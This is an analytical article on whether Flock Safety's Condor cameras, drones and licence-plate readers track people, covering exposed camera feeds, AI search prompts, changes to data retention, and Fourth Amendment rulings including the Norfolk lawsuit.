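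In the previous frame, the woman's box was centered on pixel 1,436. The new frame contains two people, one at pixel 1,440 and one at pixel 610. At ten frames a second, someone walking at an ordinary pace moves only about four pixels between frames, so the software matches her to the box at 1,440. The center of the picture is pixel 960, which puts her 480 pixels to the right. For a lens without distortion, the angle is:

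angle = arctan(offset ÷ half the picture's width × tan(half the view))

= arctan(480 ÷ 960 × tan 45°) = arctan(0.5) ≈ 26.6°

The camera turns 26.6 degrees to the right to point the zoom lens at her. She is a quarter of the picture's width from the center, but turning the camera a quarter of its 90-degree field of view, or 22.5 degrees, would miss her. That turn would be about four degrees short, and the zoomed picture extends only 2.5 degrees to either side of its center.

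If the turn takes half a second, she walks another two feet. She is then about one degree to the right of center, or roughly 390 pixels in the zoomed picture. The camera has to turn again, or she will walk out of the close-up in less than a second. In the wide view, which covers 200 feet of the path, she could walk for 44 seconds, from one edge to the other, without the camera moving. So if a close-up at this distance shows the same walker for ten seconds, the camera must have been turning to follow them.

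### Where the camera loses someone

Security Magazine's *Intelligently Tracks Objects* (2012) notes that a camera might lose a target that passes behind a stationary object because it can't predict where the target will go next. Software can keep track of a person who is briefly hidden by assuming that they keep the same speed and direction. If the woman walks behind a nine-foot kiosk, the software would predict that she'll come out the other side two seconds later, but the prediction will be wrong if she stops to read a poster or turns back.

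In a crowd, the software may also confuse one person with another. When two women in dark coats pass each other, their boxes overlap, and the camera may start following the wrong woman. An officer watching the close-up may not notice.

Flock Safety explains in *Stop Choosing Between Coverage and Clarity* that a camera with one lens loses the broader scene when it zooms in for detail. Its two-lens model records both views at once, which probably makes it easier to find someone again after the close-up loses them. The zoom lens can still point in only one direction at a time. Poor detection can also prevent a camera from following someone at all. Verkada, a competitor, warns in *Set up Sentry Mode for the CP52-E* that environmental factors can affect the accuracy of its equivalent feature. Verkada labels the setting that makes its camera zoom in on people "Follow People."

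Once the woman leaves the first camera's view, a second camera will detect a person but can't automatically match her to the earlier footage. Software would need a description of her clothes or a numerical summary of her appearance to compare with the new picture. Timing can also help. On a path with few exits, a man who passes one camera and reaches the next a few minutes later is easy to match, but this wouldn't work outside a busy train station.

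Flock advertises a feature called Visual Alerts that can "automatically track vehicles of interest across all live video feeds." To follow a person, an officer can set an alert for a description or match the pictures by eye, but there is no good evidence that Flock's Condor cameras automatically track a particular pedestrian from one camera to the next.

Investigators can still do the work themselves. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a webinar in which New Orleans police and Flock staff discussed the Bourbon Street attack of January 1, 2025, which killed 14 people. Matt Patin, a former New Orleans officer who now works for Flock, said they used cameras and plate readers to retrace the attacker's movements from his arrival in the city a day or two earlier until the attack. The footage came to seven terabytes. Police would rarely put that much effort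 into an ordinary case, and the attacker's vehicle may have made the job easier, but the result was a record of a person's movements, produced partly with video cameras.

### What the exposed cameras showed

The best public evidence of Condors following people comes from live video that Flock mistakenly left viewable without a password. 404 Media and Benn Jordan watched it in December 2025. One camera on the Peachtree Creek Greenway, a bike path in Brookhaven, Georgia, zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and followed him as he passed. Minutes later he appeared on another exposed camera farther down the path. The picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone.

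The first camera followed him, but the reporters worked out that the second camera showed the same man. They recognized a man on rollerblades on a path where he had few other places to go. An officer watching the same two feeds could have done that just as easily, so following a person between cameras doesn't require special software, at least in a quiet place.

Jordan also visited the path. In 404 Media's podcast interview *How Benn Jordan Discovered Flock's Cameras Were Left Streaming to the Internet*, he said that the cameras made noise as they moved and that he could see them following him. The host, who had seen Flock present the feature to police, recalled the company saying that its AI automatically tracks people in case officers later need the footage as evidence. His paraphrase matches what the cameras were doing.

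The exposed cameras also held about a month of recordings. In *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*, by the Florida station WPTV, Jordan said a viewer could learn that a particular woman "walks alone on this forest trail at 7 p.m." A stalker could learn a routine like this from a single camera if it kept enough video.

Reports differ slightly on how many cameras were exposed. Jordan said he found about 40, though he didn't keep a proper count, and that Jon Gaines, a security researcher, then found more with better search terms. 404 Media said 40 to 60 in a video filmed in Bakersfield and "at least 60" in its article. Law Officer's *Flock Exposed* (2025) puts the number at nearly 70, Engadget at 70 or more, and Durden at over 70. Thomas, Flock's communications chief, later said roughly 60 to 70. His figure is probably the best, since Flock can check its own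 records and has no reason to exaggerate.

Law Officer and Engadget say that many of the exposed devices were Condors, which suggests that some were not. Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) mentions only Condors and says the problem didn't affect any plate readers, audio devices or trailers.

Flock said the cause was a "troubleshooting-only debug interface" on a "very small number" of cameras. In an email to police that WPTV obtained, it said these cameras were part of routine testing with cellular carriers. In June 2026, Thomas said Verizon had supplied SIM cards with public internet addresses. The three accounts are consistent if Flock's test cameras got the wrong SIM cards, which let outsiders reach the debug interface. But that wouldn't explain why the interface had no password.

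Flock also said that the interface didn't allow "camera control." WPTV reports that outsiders could delete video, and 404 Media reports that they could change settings. Flock and the news outlets could both be right if Flock meant only that nobody could steer the lens. Its claim that viewers saw nothing more than they could have seen from a public road is much weaker, because someone standing on a road can't watch the previous month's video or zoom in on a stranger's phone. Police in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, confirmed that the exposure affected at least one downtown camera, but Nieland (2025), in *Vendor error 'exposed' some Cedar Rapids police cameras*, reports that it was unclear for how long.

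### Is it tracking or object detection?

The June 2026 television investigation tested a Condor on a trail in Georgia. According to Guessing Headlights, the camera kept following a reporter when he changed direction. Operators can program many movable cameras to sweep back and forth, and a sweep might happen to match someone walking in a straight line, but it is unlikely to match someone who suddenly turns around. An operator with a joystick could also have followed him, but Thomas didn't give that explanation. According to Durden, Thomas attributed Guardian Mode to object detection and denied that it was persistent tracking.

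In computer vision, tracking means following the same person from frame to frame, and detection is usually one step in that process. Calling Guardian Mode object detection therefore describes only part of what it does.

Thomas could be right about the software if Guardian Mode skips the matching step and turns toward whichever person the detector scores highest in each frame. Such a camera might jump from one person to another when two people walk past each other, but with one walker on an empty trail it would behave just like a camera that tracks. The published accounts of the demonstration mention only one walker, so they don't rule this out. Even if true, it would be a poor defense, because the camera would still be following the person in front of it.

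Flock has also described the feature as tracking. In *Top Features of Flock's Mobile Security Trailers* (2025), Flock Safety says that Guardian Mode can "automatically detect and track individuals and vehicles" and that their movements "are automatically tracked." This is advertising, and Flock presents tracking as a benefit to customers who want a camera that does it.

Flock Safety's post announcing Guardian Mode is more cautious. It says the feature "detects and locates" people and vehicles and captures "fixed points in time, not continuous tracking." Flock published the post in August 2024 but updated it on June 26, 2026, eleven days after the television report, so the denial may have been added then. The trailer page has a nearly identical passage with "track" in place of "locates," which makes a later edit more likely, though Flock could have used different words for different products.

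"Fixed points in time" sounds like Thomas's defense of the plate readers in IPVM's *Flock Tracks You* (2026), where he calls each read "a single point in time from a single location." The phrase doesn't fit Guardian Mode, which Flock advertises in the same passage as capturing "high-resolution video." Flock may mean that the camera zooms in briefly and then returns to its wide view, following people only in bursts. That would make "not continuous" more reasonable, but the camera would still be tracking people during each burst.

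Thomas's denial is defensible only if tracking means keeping a lasting record of where one person goes, which a single Condor doesn't produce. Computer vision researchers and Flock's own advertising both use the word without that requirement. Thomas was also answering questions about a camera that visibly turns to follow people.

### Drones after an emergency call

A drone can move with the person, which avoids the Condor's main limitation. The Atlanta newspaper AJC reports in *Flock Safety's fastest-growing business is police drones* (2026) that police in Dunwoody, Georgia, use a drone to locate incidents and gather information before officers arrive. Flock's drones can fly at about 20 times walking pace, so a person on foot can't outrun one and would have to go indoors or find cover.

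In nearby Gwinnett County, a police drone found a suspect and began tracking him before officers reached the scene of a reported domestic dispute involving a gun, according to WSB-TV's *Gwinnett police drone tracks suspect in real time* (2026). The drone may not have been Flock's, but the case shows how police use the technology. Few people would object to this use, because officers knew what they were looking for and why, and they could see the suspect before they approached him.

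Flock's drones can follow a car automatically, but it's less clear how much of the work is automated when they follow a person. Flock Safety's *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025) introduces Vehicle Follow, which lets a pilot click on a vehicle and have the drone match its speed and direction. The software predicts the vehicle's path when trees or buildings hide it. Flock doesn't claim in that announcement that the feature works on pedestrians. Flock Safety's *Flock Alpha* advertises "clear detection and tracking day or night," but that could refer to people or vehicles. When SlashGear says a drone trails a person, a pilot may well be steering it.

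Flock also sells drones to businesses. DroneLife, a drone news site, reports that a store could send one to follow a suspected shoplifter onto the street and see whether they get into a vehicle. Flock says its Alpha drone can read a license plate from up to 2,000 feet away. If a drone follows an unknown pedestrian to a car and records the plate, police can look up the registered owner and search for the car on plate readers across the area.

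A police drone normally flies in response to a particular call, whereas a Condor in Guardian Mode follows people who have done nothing to attract attention. That makes the drone's use easier to justify, but Flock is reducing the work needed to use drones. With permission from federal aviation regulators, one pilot can operate four at once, and can replace a drone in the middle of a mission. Jordan argued in the podcast that the hours needed to follow someone used to discourage police from doing it for frivolous reasons. Flock now lets officers launch a drone from a phone, which weakens that limit.

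### Watching a protest from a dashboard

In the webinar that covered the New Orleans attack, Flock also taught police how to watch public events, including protests, parades, bike races and Fourth of July fireworks. Flock held the webinar in 2025, and 404 Media reported on it in September 2026. Caity Peak, Flock's director of market management, asked police to imagine commanding the response to a No Kings protest, one of a series of demonstrations against President Trump. She said an officer could use a FlockOS dashboard of Denver to see live video "as that protest moves throughout the park."

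Peak said police could use the video to monitor a protest without having officers there "making it worse, getting attention." Some of her examples were routine, such as spotting blocked traffic before drivers get angry. Her argument is sensible, and a few cameras may intimidate protesters less than a line of police. But protesters are also less likely to know that police are watching them, and an operator viewing the whole crowd can zoom in on one person.

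An operator can follow a crowd through a park by switching between cameras or turning them as people move, without software that distinguishes one protester from another. If the cameras are connected to FreeForm, police could also search the video later for someone in a particular shirt. Peak demonstrated FreeForm on cars with multicolored wheels at an illegal street racing event, so 404 Media's account doesn't show Flock teaching police to search for individual protesters.

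Citing the webinar, 404 Media calls Flock's public description of its plate readers "wildly misleading." That is a bit too strong, because most of the protest example involved live video from cameras that aren't plate readers, including some that Flock doesn't own. The criticism is fairer when applied to how Flock presents itself as a company. Flock says more than 4,800 cities run FlockOS.

### How many Condors there are

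There is no reliable public count of Condors. The 120,000 cameras Flock reported to Axios aren't divided by type, though most are probably plate readers. Flock has also made Condors harder to count by renaming them. Flock Safety's *Top 10 Questions Answered from Flock's Community Safety Webinar* (2025) lists the former Condor as "Video."

Police in Albany, Georgia, had 159 Condors in September 2025, according to *Albany Police Department*, an entry in Atlas of Surveillance, a database of police technology. The database also lists 22 for police in Carrollton, Georgia, and five for police in Marietta, Georgia. Together, the three departments had 186, nearly three times the number of cameras exposed online, so the exposed cameras were only a small part of the total.

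In *The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation*, van Pelt describes the log of a 2025 search that reached a much larger number of cameras, more than 257,000. Flock said a bug had started the search on more cameras than the user intended, and that nobody viewed any footage from them. Van Pelt thinks the number includes Condors and perhaps retailers' cameras, but acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial. Even if every entry was a real camera, the log doesn't show how many were Condors.

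The total is therefore a guess, but plate readers almost certainly far outnumber Condors. Flock has at least 5,000 police customers. If one in five had five Condors each, as Marietta did, there would be 5,000 Condors, or about one for every 24 of the cameras Flock reported to Axios. Businesses would add more, and a few cities like Albany could raise the number considerably.

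## How repeated plate sightings show where a driver has been

Flock's plate readers can't turn to follow anyone, and each one covers only a short stretch of road. But there are far more of them than Condors, and license plates make it easy to link pictures of the same car. Flock's strongest defense is that each picture captures a separate moment and shows only a car, so a plate reader doesn't track continuously or track a person. Josh Thomas, its communications chief, has made this argument more than once.

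### The "points in time" argument

In its blog post denying mass surveillance, Flock Safety adds that the vast majority of images play no part in any investigation and that the system deletes them before anyone sees them.

A detective who tails a suspect chooses whom to watch beforehand, while a plate reader photographs every car that passes. Normally nobody has a list of one car's movements until an officer searches for its plate, and officers never search for most drivers' plates. If tracking means paying attention to where someone goes, Flock's customers aren't tracking most of the people who drive past their cameras.

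Critics who say that Flock tracks everyone tend to leave out how often police ask for the list of a car's sightings. But police can ask for it at any time until the system deletes the pictures. They can also pick a driver today and see where the car was last week, which a detective who starts tailing someone today can't do.

### How a search joins the sightings

To turn plate records into a route, software only has to select the ones with a given plate and sort them by time. Here is an invented result for one car on one Thursday:

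| Time | Camera |
|---|---|
| 7:42 a.m. | Elm Street, leaving a subdivision |
| 7:55 a.m. | Route 9, entering an office park |
| 5:31 p.m. | Route 9, leaving the office park |
| 5:38 p.m. | Hill Road, north end |
| 6:47 p.m. | Hill Road, south end |
| 6:52 p.m. | Elm Street, entering the subdivision |

The six cameras recorded the car for a few seconds in total. An officer reading the list would still conclude that the driver probably lives in the subdivision and works at the office park.

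The hour on Hill Road reveals more. Suppose its two cameras are a mile apart, which takes two minutes to drive at 30 miles an hour. The car took 69 minutes, so it spent about 67 of them parked or off the road. If a church, a gym and a clinic are the only places to stop along that mile, the officer has three places to ask about, even though no camera photographed the car at any of them.

The main problem with the "points in time" argument is that two pictures of a car limit where it could have gone between them. Flock treats that time as time when it knows nothing about the car. A GPS tracker also records separate points, and few people would deny that it is tracking a car if it reports the car's position once a minute.

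Unlike a GPS tracker, which travels with the car, plate readers stay where customers put them, so in a town with three cameras the same Thursday might produce a single sighting. How much a search reveals depends mostly on how many cameras are near the places a person drives.

### A commute past 22 cameras

The Atlanta area, where Flock began, has many of its cameras. Rose and Hurley (2026), in *Flock was founded in Atlanta*, reported for CNN that Alex Wittlin passes 22 cameras on his six-mile drive home from work. That averages one every 1,440 feet, or about one every 33 seconds at 30 miles an hour.

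Flock says each of its plate readers covers a corridor of 40 to 70 feet. Even at 70 feet, 22 of them would cover 1,540 feet, or just under 5% of the route. Anyone who searched for the plate would still know which roads he took and, to within about half a minute, when he reached each part of them, even though Flock could truthfully say that its cameras miss 95% of the drive.

Suppose that all 22 are Flock plate readers, that the drive to work passes as many as the drive home, and that every pass produces a readable picture. With 22 working days in a 30-day period, the database would hold:

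- 30 days: 22 cameras × 2 trips × 22 days = 968 sightings
- One week: 22 cameras × 2 trips × 5 days = 220 sightings

The true numbers are probably lower. The readers photograph the rear of a car, so a camera aimed at homebound traffic may miss the same car in the morning. If the cameras recorded only the drive home, the totals would be 484 and 110. Dirt, bad weather and broken cameras would reduce the totals further. The 22 cameras may also have several owners, and an officer would see only the sightings that the owners share with the officer's department.

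Three or four sightings per trip would be enough to show the route and usual times of this commute, so missing some would make little difference. For the same reason, 968 sightings reveal less than the number suggests, because most repeat what the others show. A single sighting outside a clinic on a Saturday could reveal more about a driver than a month of trips to work.

The database has no record of the time a driver spends in a town without cameras, on a train or in a friend's car, and it can't show what the driver does after parking.

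### From the car to the driver

Thomas also argues that the picture shows a car, not a person. Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, undercut this in a video on the same company web page. IPVM quotes him as saying that plates are "required specifically to correlate to ownership of that vehicle." Haley was making a legal argument that drivers have no claim to privacy in their plates, but he was also describing how police get from a plate to a name.

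Flock has been working to make it faster to get from a plate to a person. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* describes leaked audio about Nova, the Flock product that connects camera data with other records. According to the article, Flock wanted police to be able to "jump from LPR to person," and planned to use data brokers, people lookup services and data from breaches. In marketing quoted by IPVM, Flock promises that Nova will "connect the dots between people." That is hard to reconcile with Flock's claim that a plate read is only about a car.

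A car's routine can suggest who was driving when its registration doesn't settle it. If a married couple own a car together and it spends every weekday at the hospital where one of them works, that spouse is probably the driver. Flock Safety's *Privacy and Ethics Factsheet* describes a Safe List on which residents can register their plates, so that after a crime customers can quickly separate residents' cars from everyone else's. The list is meant to rule neighbors out, but it also shows which plates belong to people who live nearby.

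A car's registration may name a company or someone other than the driver, because people borrow, rent and steal cars, and drive them for work. Joel Feder, a writer for the car site The Drive, was driving a Range Rover on loan from Jaguar Land Rover when police stopped him over a mistyped plate. Looking up the owner would have given police the carmaker's name, but they found Feder because the cameras showed where the car was and they could stop it.

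Flock is right that a plate reader doesn't identify the driver, but that doesn't always protect people, because one person's trips can be attributed to someone else. If a son borrows his mother's car and passes a camera near a burglary, the record points to her, and she may have to prove that she was at home.

Leaving the driver's name out of plate records protects people least from someone they know. Fortune (2026) reports that a police officer, Christopher Goodson, made more than 700 unauthorized searches for his estranged wife's car between September 2024 and June 2026, before his arrest in August. Someone in that position can probably guess who is driving and why they made most of the trips.

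### Searching for a pattern instead of a plate

The searches described so far start with a particular car. Flock also has tools that start with a pattern of movement and return the cars that fit it.

In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, Stanley (2025) objected for the ACLU that several Flock features use the camera network to create suspicion, whereas an ordinary plate search starts from a suspicion that police already have. Flock had announced one of these features, Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" turn up in more than one state. Another, Convoy Search, finds vehicles that cameras often record together, and a third finds vehicles recorded at several chosen locations.

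Flock's wording doesn't make fully clear whether Multi-State Insights does this. "Suspect vehicles" could mean cars that police have already listed, in which case the alert only reports where a known suspect went. But Flock also tells departments they can use plate data to "detect patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states," which fits Stanley's reading better. Crossing a state line twice a day can be routine, as it is for someone who lives in Kansas City, Kansas, and works in Kansas City, Missouri.

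Stanley asks whether any movement pattern is typical of criminals but uncommon among innocent people. Convoy Search looks for cars that travel together, but strangers' cars can do that too. Suppose a stranger drives the same six miles home as Wittlin, at the same time, on 15 evenings a month. The two cars would pass 22 cameras together each time, producing 330 joint sightings a month. Software could discount pairs of cars on busy commuter routes, but Stanley notes that the public doesn't know how Flock's algorithms work or how often they are wrong.

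He also worries about bias, because an algorithm trained on past arrests could treat people from heavily policed neighborhoods as more suspicious. That would be a serious flaw, but the concern applies less to a simple rule such as "seen in two states," which needs no training data. Flock hasn't disclosed whether it uses a trained algorithm or simple rules.

In August 2026, WIRED described a much more ambitious tool, OS Investigate, which Flock previously called Nightshift. It is still in testing and can also search an area of a map for someone by physical description. According to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*, WIRED's reporters and a security researcher known as Buchodi found the tool's code on Flock's login portal and built a mock-up of the interface. They never had access to the working tool. The code contained 69 prewritten prompts, which officers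 can edit before running them.

Nineteen of the prompts WIRED examined look for patterns, according to The Next Web's *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026). Fourteen don't need a plate, a name or a physical description. An officer supplies a place, a period and a kind of behavior, such as visiting three or more shops in three days. From a plate, the tool can find someone's name, home address, phone number, relatives and online accounts. One prompt, which doesn't begin with a car, finds everyone with more than two arrests in two years, maps where they live and requests a detailed "workup" on three of them.

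Another prompt is meant to find possible witnesses by listing the vehicles that cameras recorded most often in a neighborhood over the past 14 days, at a chosen time of day. Gizmodo reports that the tool leaves out buses, semi-trucks, trailers and business-owned vans, so the results would be mostly private cars. A commuter who passed the same camera in the evening rush on all 10 working days in that period could easily appear near the top. Police could reasonably use the list to ask him whether he saw a crash, but it would be poor evidence that he was involved in a burglary.

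The prompts for this tool are about where and when cars appear, so the headlines about it are a little misleading. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* refers to people's "driving habits," which could suggest that software recognizes drivers by how they brake or change lanes. The Next Web's "search people by movement" is closer, but the movements are mostly those of cars, and information about the people comes from other records.

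Flock told WIRED that OS Investigate, which may still change before a wider release, is separate from its plate reader technology and helps investigators use information their agencies already have. It didn't dispute the features WIRED described.

The code shows the interface Flock built for officers, but not what checks run on its servers, how good the results are or whether police have used them in a real case. Flock's reply is still unconvincing. The company may well sell OS Investigate as a separate product, but the tool uses plate scans, and joining information police already had into a list of a car's movements gives them a new capability.

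Noel Pichardo, a former police officer who reviewed the prompts for WIRED, said they made it impossible to deny that Flock "literally tracks people." Chad Marlow of the ACLU was more worried about fishing for crimes. He said asking an AI whether it sees any criminal patterns is different from telling it to find some. Buchodi thought the tool could be quite useful to investigators but would also flag many innocent activities.

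### What the August 2026 changes do to the record

On August 13, a few days before WIRED's report, Flock announced that it was cutting its default storage period for plate data from 30 days to seven. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, called seven days a recommended period. On a later page, Flock Safety says the seven-day default is for new police customers, so Axios was right to report that the change applies "in some places." Departments that already had Flock cameras apparently keep their old setting unless they change it, and any agency can choose a longer period if state or local rules allow it.

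Where a department does adopt the change, the commuter's 968 sightings fall to 220, a cut of 77%. His working hours and route would still be obvious from five days of driving, but less frequent trips would be much harder to find. Someone who goes to a support group every Wednesday would leave about four visits in a 30-day record but only one in a seven-day record, which is too few to show a habit. A trip to a clinic three weeks ago would no longer appear.

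The cut has a limited effect on police searches. The ACLU quotes Flock's statement that roughly 90% of searches already happen within a week of the data's collection. For the rest, officers can use Evidence Mode by tying a search to a case number. The 90% figure also makes the old default look hard to justify, since Flock's customers were keeping records of everyone's movements for an extra 23 days to serve about a tenth of their searches.

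A shorter storage period does little to stop someone who searches often and saves the results. That person can cover a whole year with about 12 searches if data is stored for 30 days, or about 52 if it is stored for seven. Goodson ran 700 searches over at most 22 months, an average of more than one a day, so he would have missed very little under a seven-day limit.

The auditing tool that Flock is making mandatory, which locks out users after abnormal searches, is better suited to cases like his. Its case number and automated review features were previously optional, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that only about a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers used one of the features now required. Many departments will therefore gain a new safeguard. The tool makes it harder for an officer to look at the movement record repeatedly without anyone noticing, but it doesn't remove anything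 from that record.

The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, dismissed the changes as "window dressing." Its attorney Robert Frommer said that storage is still up to each department and that audits don't work when the people doing them are understaffed. Both criticisms are reasonable, but "window dressing" is too dismissive of a lockout that doesn't depend on an auditor reading the logs.

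OS Investigate fits poorly with both changes. Its witness prompt covers 14 days by default, twice the storage period that Flock now recommends. A single pattern search can also return many drivers, so an officer could look into a whole neighborhood without the repeated lookups that would make one person's searches stand out. Flock could design limits for the tool before releasing it.

### Why it is harder to trace someone on foot

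A car's plate number is the same at every camera and on every day, and software can compare two plates exactly. Pedestrians display nothing comparable. Plate matching also works over very long distances. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* recounts that, in the Johnson County case, the sheriff's office searched more than 80,000 cameras for one woman.

To make the same kind of record for someone on foot, Flock would have to store something that links sightings of the same person, as a plate does for a car. A biometric template of the person's face would be the closest substitute, since it would still work after a change of clothes. A numerical summary of the person's clothes and build could link sightings within a day but would often fail the next morning. Either way, the system would need to store the template or summary with the time and camera for each sighting,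 compare it with those from other cameras, and give apparent matches a shared label, such as "person 4,817."

Small errors would add up. Suppose software matches a walker correctly from one camera to the next 90% of the time. A walk past 22 cameras has 21 such links, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.9^21, or about 11%. After one wrong match, the record would continue with a stranger's movements. By contrast, when software fails to read a plate, it usually leaves a gap in the car's record, which resumes at the next correct reading.

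Flock has some of what it would need for facial recognition. 404 Media reports that customers can set Condor cameras to zoom in on people's faces, so the stored video contains images that facial recognition software could use. If FreeForm works like most such search tools, it already stores numbers that summarize each person's appearance, and its watch list can check several cameras for someone who fits a description.

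There is no good public evidence that Flock gives pedestrians a lasting label or automatically joins their sightings into a route. The code and search logs that outsiders have examined show officers searching by description, with no sign that the software links pictures of the same person. Outsiders can't rule out such linking because they haven't seen what Flock's servers store. A training video in which an officer clicks on one pedestrian and gets a list of that person's other sightings would be strong evidence, but no such video is publicly known.

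## What US law treats as tracking

Flock says its plate readers are "incapable of tracking the whole of anyone's movements." The wording closely follows a 2018 US Supreme Court ruling that people can reasonably expect privacy "in the whole of their physical movements," so Flock's denial is also a legal argument. If courts decide that a database of plate sightings does track people in this sense, police will probably need a warrant to use it.

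The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually have to show a judge that they have probable cause before they conduct a search, but the amendment doesn't limit police actions that don't count as searches. Watching a car on the street has traditionally not counted. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in going from one place to another. Courts now have to decide whether a stored record of many such trips is different.

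### Phone records, and dots seen from the air

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), police investigating a series of robberies obtained the phone location records of a suspect, Carpenter, without a warrant. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026), a ruling on Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, puts the total at 12,898 locations over about four months, or roughly 101 a day. Each location placed the phone only within a wedge of land of up to four square miles, but together they put Carpenter near the robberies.

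The Supreme Court held that obtaining the records was a search. It reasoned that such records can reveal a person's family, political and religious ties, and that they cost police far less than following someone. The records also let police look into the past of anyone with a phone, including people nobody suspected at the time. The Court said seven days of records was enough and left shorter periods undecided, so Flock's new seven-day default might be long enough to matter. It also said it wasn't questioning ordinary security cameras.

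Three years later the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, applied this reasoning to photographs taken from planes. In Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department (2021), a police contractor had photographed about 90% of Baltimore for around 12 hours a day and stored the images for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots. The planes didn't fly at night or in some weather, so the record had gaps of many hours. A narrow majority of the judges held that police needed a warrant to access the images.

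The court thought that showing people as dots, without a face, name or license plate, gave them little protection. Most people start and end the day at home, so police could use an address and their own files to work out who a dot was. That reasoning weakens Flock's defense that its tools don't identify anyone. In the Fourth Circuit, at least, looking at a record of an unnamed person's movements can be a Fourth Amendment search if the record is complete enough.

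Flock's people searches produce a much less complete record than the Baltimore planes, which followed everyone outdoors across nearly the whole city. A search for "woman with red handbag" brings up scattered pictures from whichever video cameras police can access. The Fourth Circuit said that people understand security cameras may film them on the street. Under current rulings, police probably don't need a warrant to search for someone by clothing. Software that linked sightings of one pedestrian across a city for weeks would be much closer to the Baltimore program, but there is no good evidence that Flock's does this.

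### The lawsuit in Norfolk

Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran, and Crystal Arrington, a healthcare worker, sued Norfolk in 2024 over its Flock plate readers. They accept that police can photograph a passing car, but they object to the stored collection of photographs, which they say lets police reconstruct where everyone has driven. Robert Frommer, one of their lawyers at the Institute for Justice, said in an Associated Press article published by Fortune that judges, rather than police officers, should decide whom to search for.

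Norfolk has 176 Flock cameras by the court's count. The plaintiffs say 175, because one isn't active. Up to four stand at a single intersection, so they cover only 75 places. Police can also use data from 43 other Flock cameras in the city, whose owners include Home Depot and Lowe's stores.

In February 2025, Judge Mark Davis refused to dismiss the case, finding that the complaint plausibly described dragnet-like surveillance. On January 27, 2026, after both sides had gathered evidence, he ruled for the city. He let the plaintiffs challenge the collection of their data even though Norfolk police had never looked up their plates, but found that the cameras didn't photograph their cars often enough to capture the whole of their movements. He wrote that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but that Norfolk's had not done so yet.

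In a press release that day, Flock Safety (2026) said the court had "definitively upheld" Norfolk's system. That overstates the ruling, in which Davis wrote "not today." Davis also limited his ruling to the functions Norfolk uses, so it doesn't cover others that Flock sells elsewhere, such as Condors or searching for people by description. Flock's claim that more than 30 courts have found that fixed plate readers don't conduct searches is better supported. Davis also described the earlier rulings as almost uniform.

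The plaintiffs appealed in February 2026 to the Fourth Circuit, the court that decided the Baltimore case. The appeal appears to be undecided. Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), a surveillance newsletter issue, still summarized local coverage of the appeal on November 23.

### How many sightings make a search

Norfolk's cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times in four and a half months of 2025. The city's expert calculated averages of 3.2 and 2.1 sightings a day. Carpenter's phone produced 101 location points a day, about 32 times Schmidt's average and 48 times Arrington's. On days when the cameras photographed a plaintiff's car more than once, the sightings were typically miles apart, with 45 to 50 minutes between them. Davis said there is no fixed number at which sightings become too many, but the difference from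 Carpenter's phone data was central to his ruling.

Soyfer and Frommer argue in *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) that Davis applied the wrong test by asking whether the cameras record "the whole, or nearly the whole" of someone's movements. They point out that the Fourth Circuit, in the Baltimore case, distinguished short-term tracking from "prolonged tracking that can reveal intimate details through habits and patterns." On that view, what police can infer from the sightings matters more than how much of a drive the cameras record.

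One of the plaintiffs' experts, the mathematician Chad Higdon-Topaz, simulated more than 15,000 typical trips in Norfolk. About 79% passed at least one camera. He found that police could infer a route from the first and last sightings in 55% of trips. For a driver with six regular trips, he estimated a 99.4% chance that police could reconstruct at least one and a 77.9% chance that they could reconstruct at least three.

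A rough check gives nearly the same answer. If police have a 55% chance of reconstructing each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of reconstructing at least one of the six is 1 − 0.45^6, or about 99.2%. But most people's trips start or end at the same home, so they aren't independent. Someone who lives far from any camera could be hard to trace on all six. Higdon-Topaz also assumed that the cameras worked under ideal conditions.

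The plaintiffs' other expert, the crime analyst Andrew Wheeler, used the real data. On a day when the cameras recorded Arrington's car 14 times, he could work out when she visited her father and for how long. He admitted that such inferences aren't certain, and the city's expert, a labor economist, called them speculative. The economist discarded about half of the raw data because plates were missing or incomplete, so his daily averages may be low.

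A Norfolk police officer testified in state court that he had used Flock data to reconstruct a suspect's route and disprove the suspect's account of it. This testimony is better evidence of how officers use the system than anything from either side's experts. Flock also offers a "Vehicle Journey Map" that plots every sighting of a car, though that doesn't prove that the cameras capture all of a person's movements.

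The plaintiffs seem to read the Baltimore decision more accurately, since the Fourth Circuit found a search there despite long gaps in the surveillance. The city can fairly answer that the planes followed people continuously while flying, which plate readers never do.

Two federal judges elsewhere disagreed on the same issue in the fall of 2026, Sanders (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. In October, Judge Sara Hill of Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy's warrantless lookup of a car. The deputy had no apparent reason for the lookup except the car's California plate, and it returned a month of data with more than 50 sightings in several states. In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning in another case. He wrote that the system collects data only when a driver passes a camera, and that each sighting is only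 a snapshot.

The number of sightings doesn't explain why Hill and Davis reached different results. At 3.2 a day, Norfolk's database would hold about 67 sightings of Schmidt's car in any 21-day period, more than the 50 or so that Hill found troubling. But the Oklahoma deputy had looked at the record, which included sightings in more than one state. None of these trial judges' rulings binds the others, so a decision from the Fourth Circuit would carry more weight.

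### What state plate reader laws leave out

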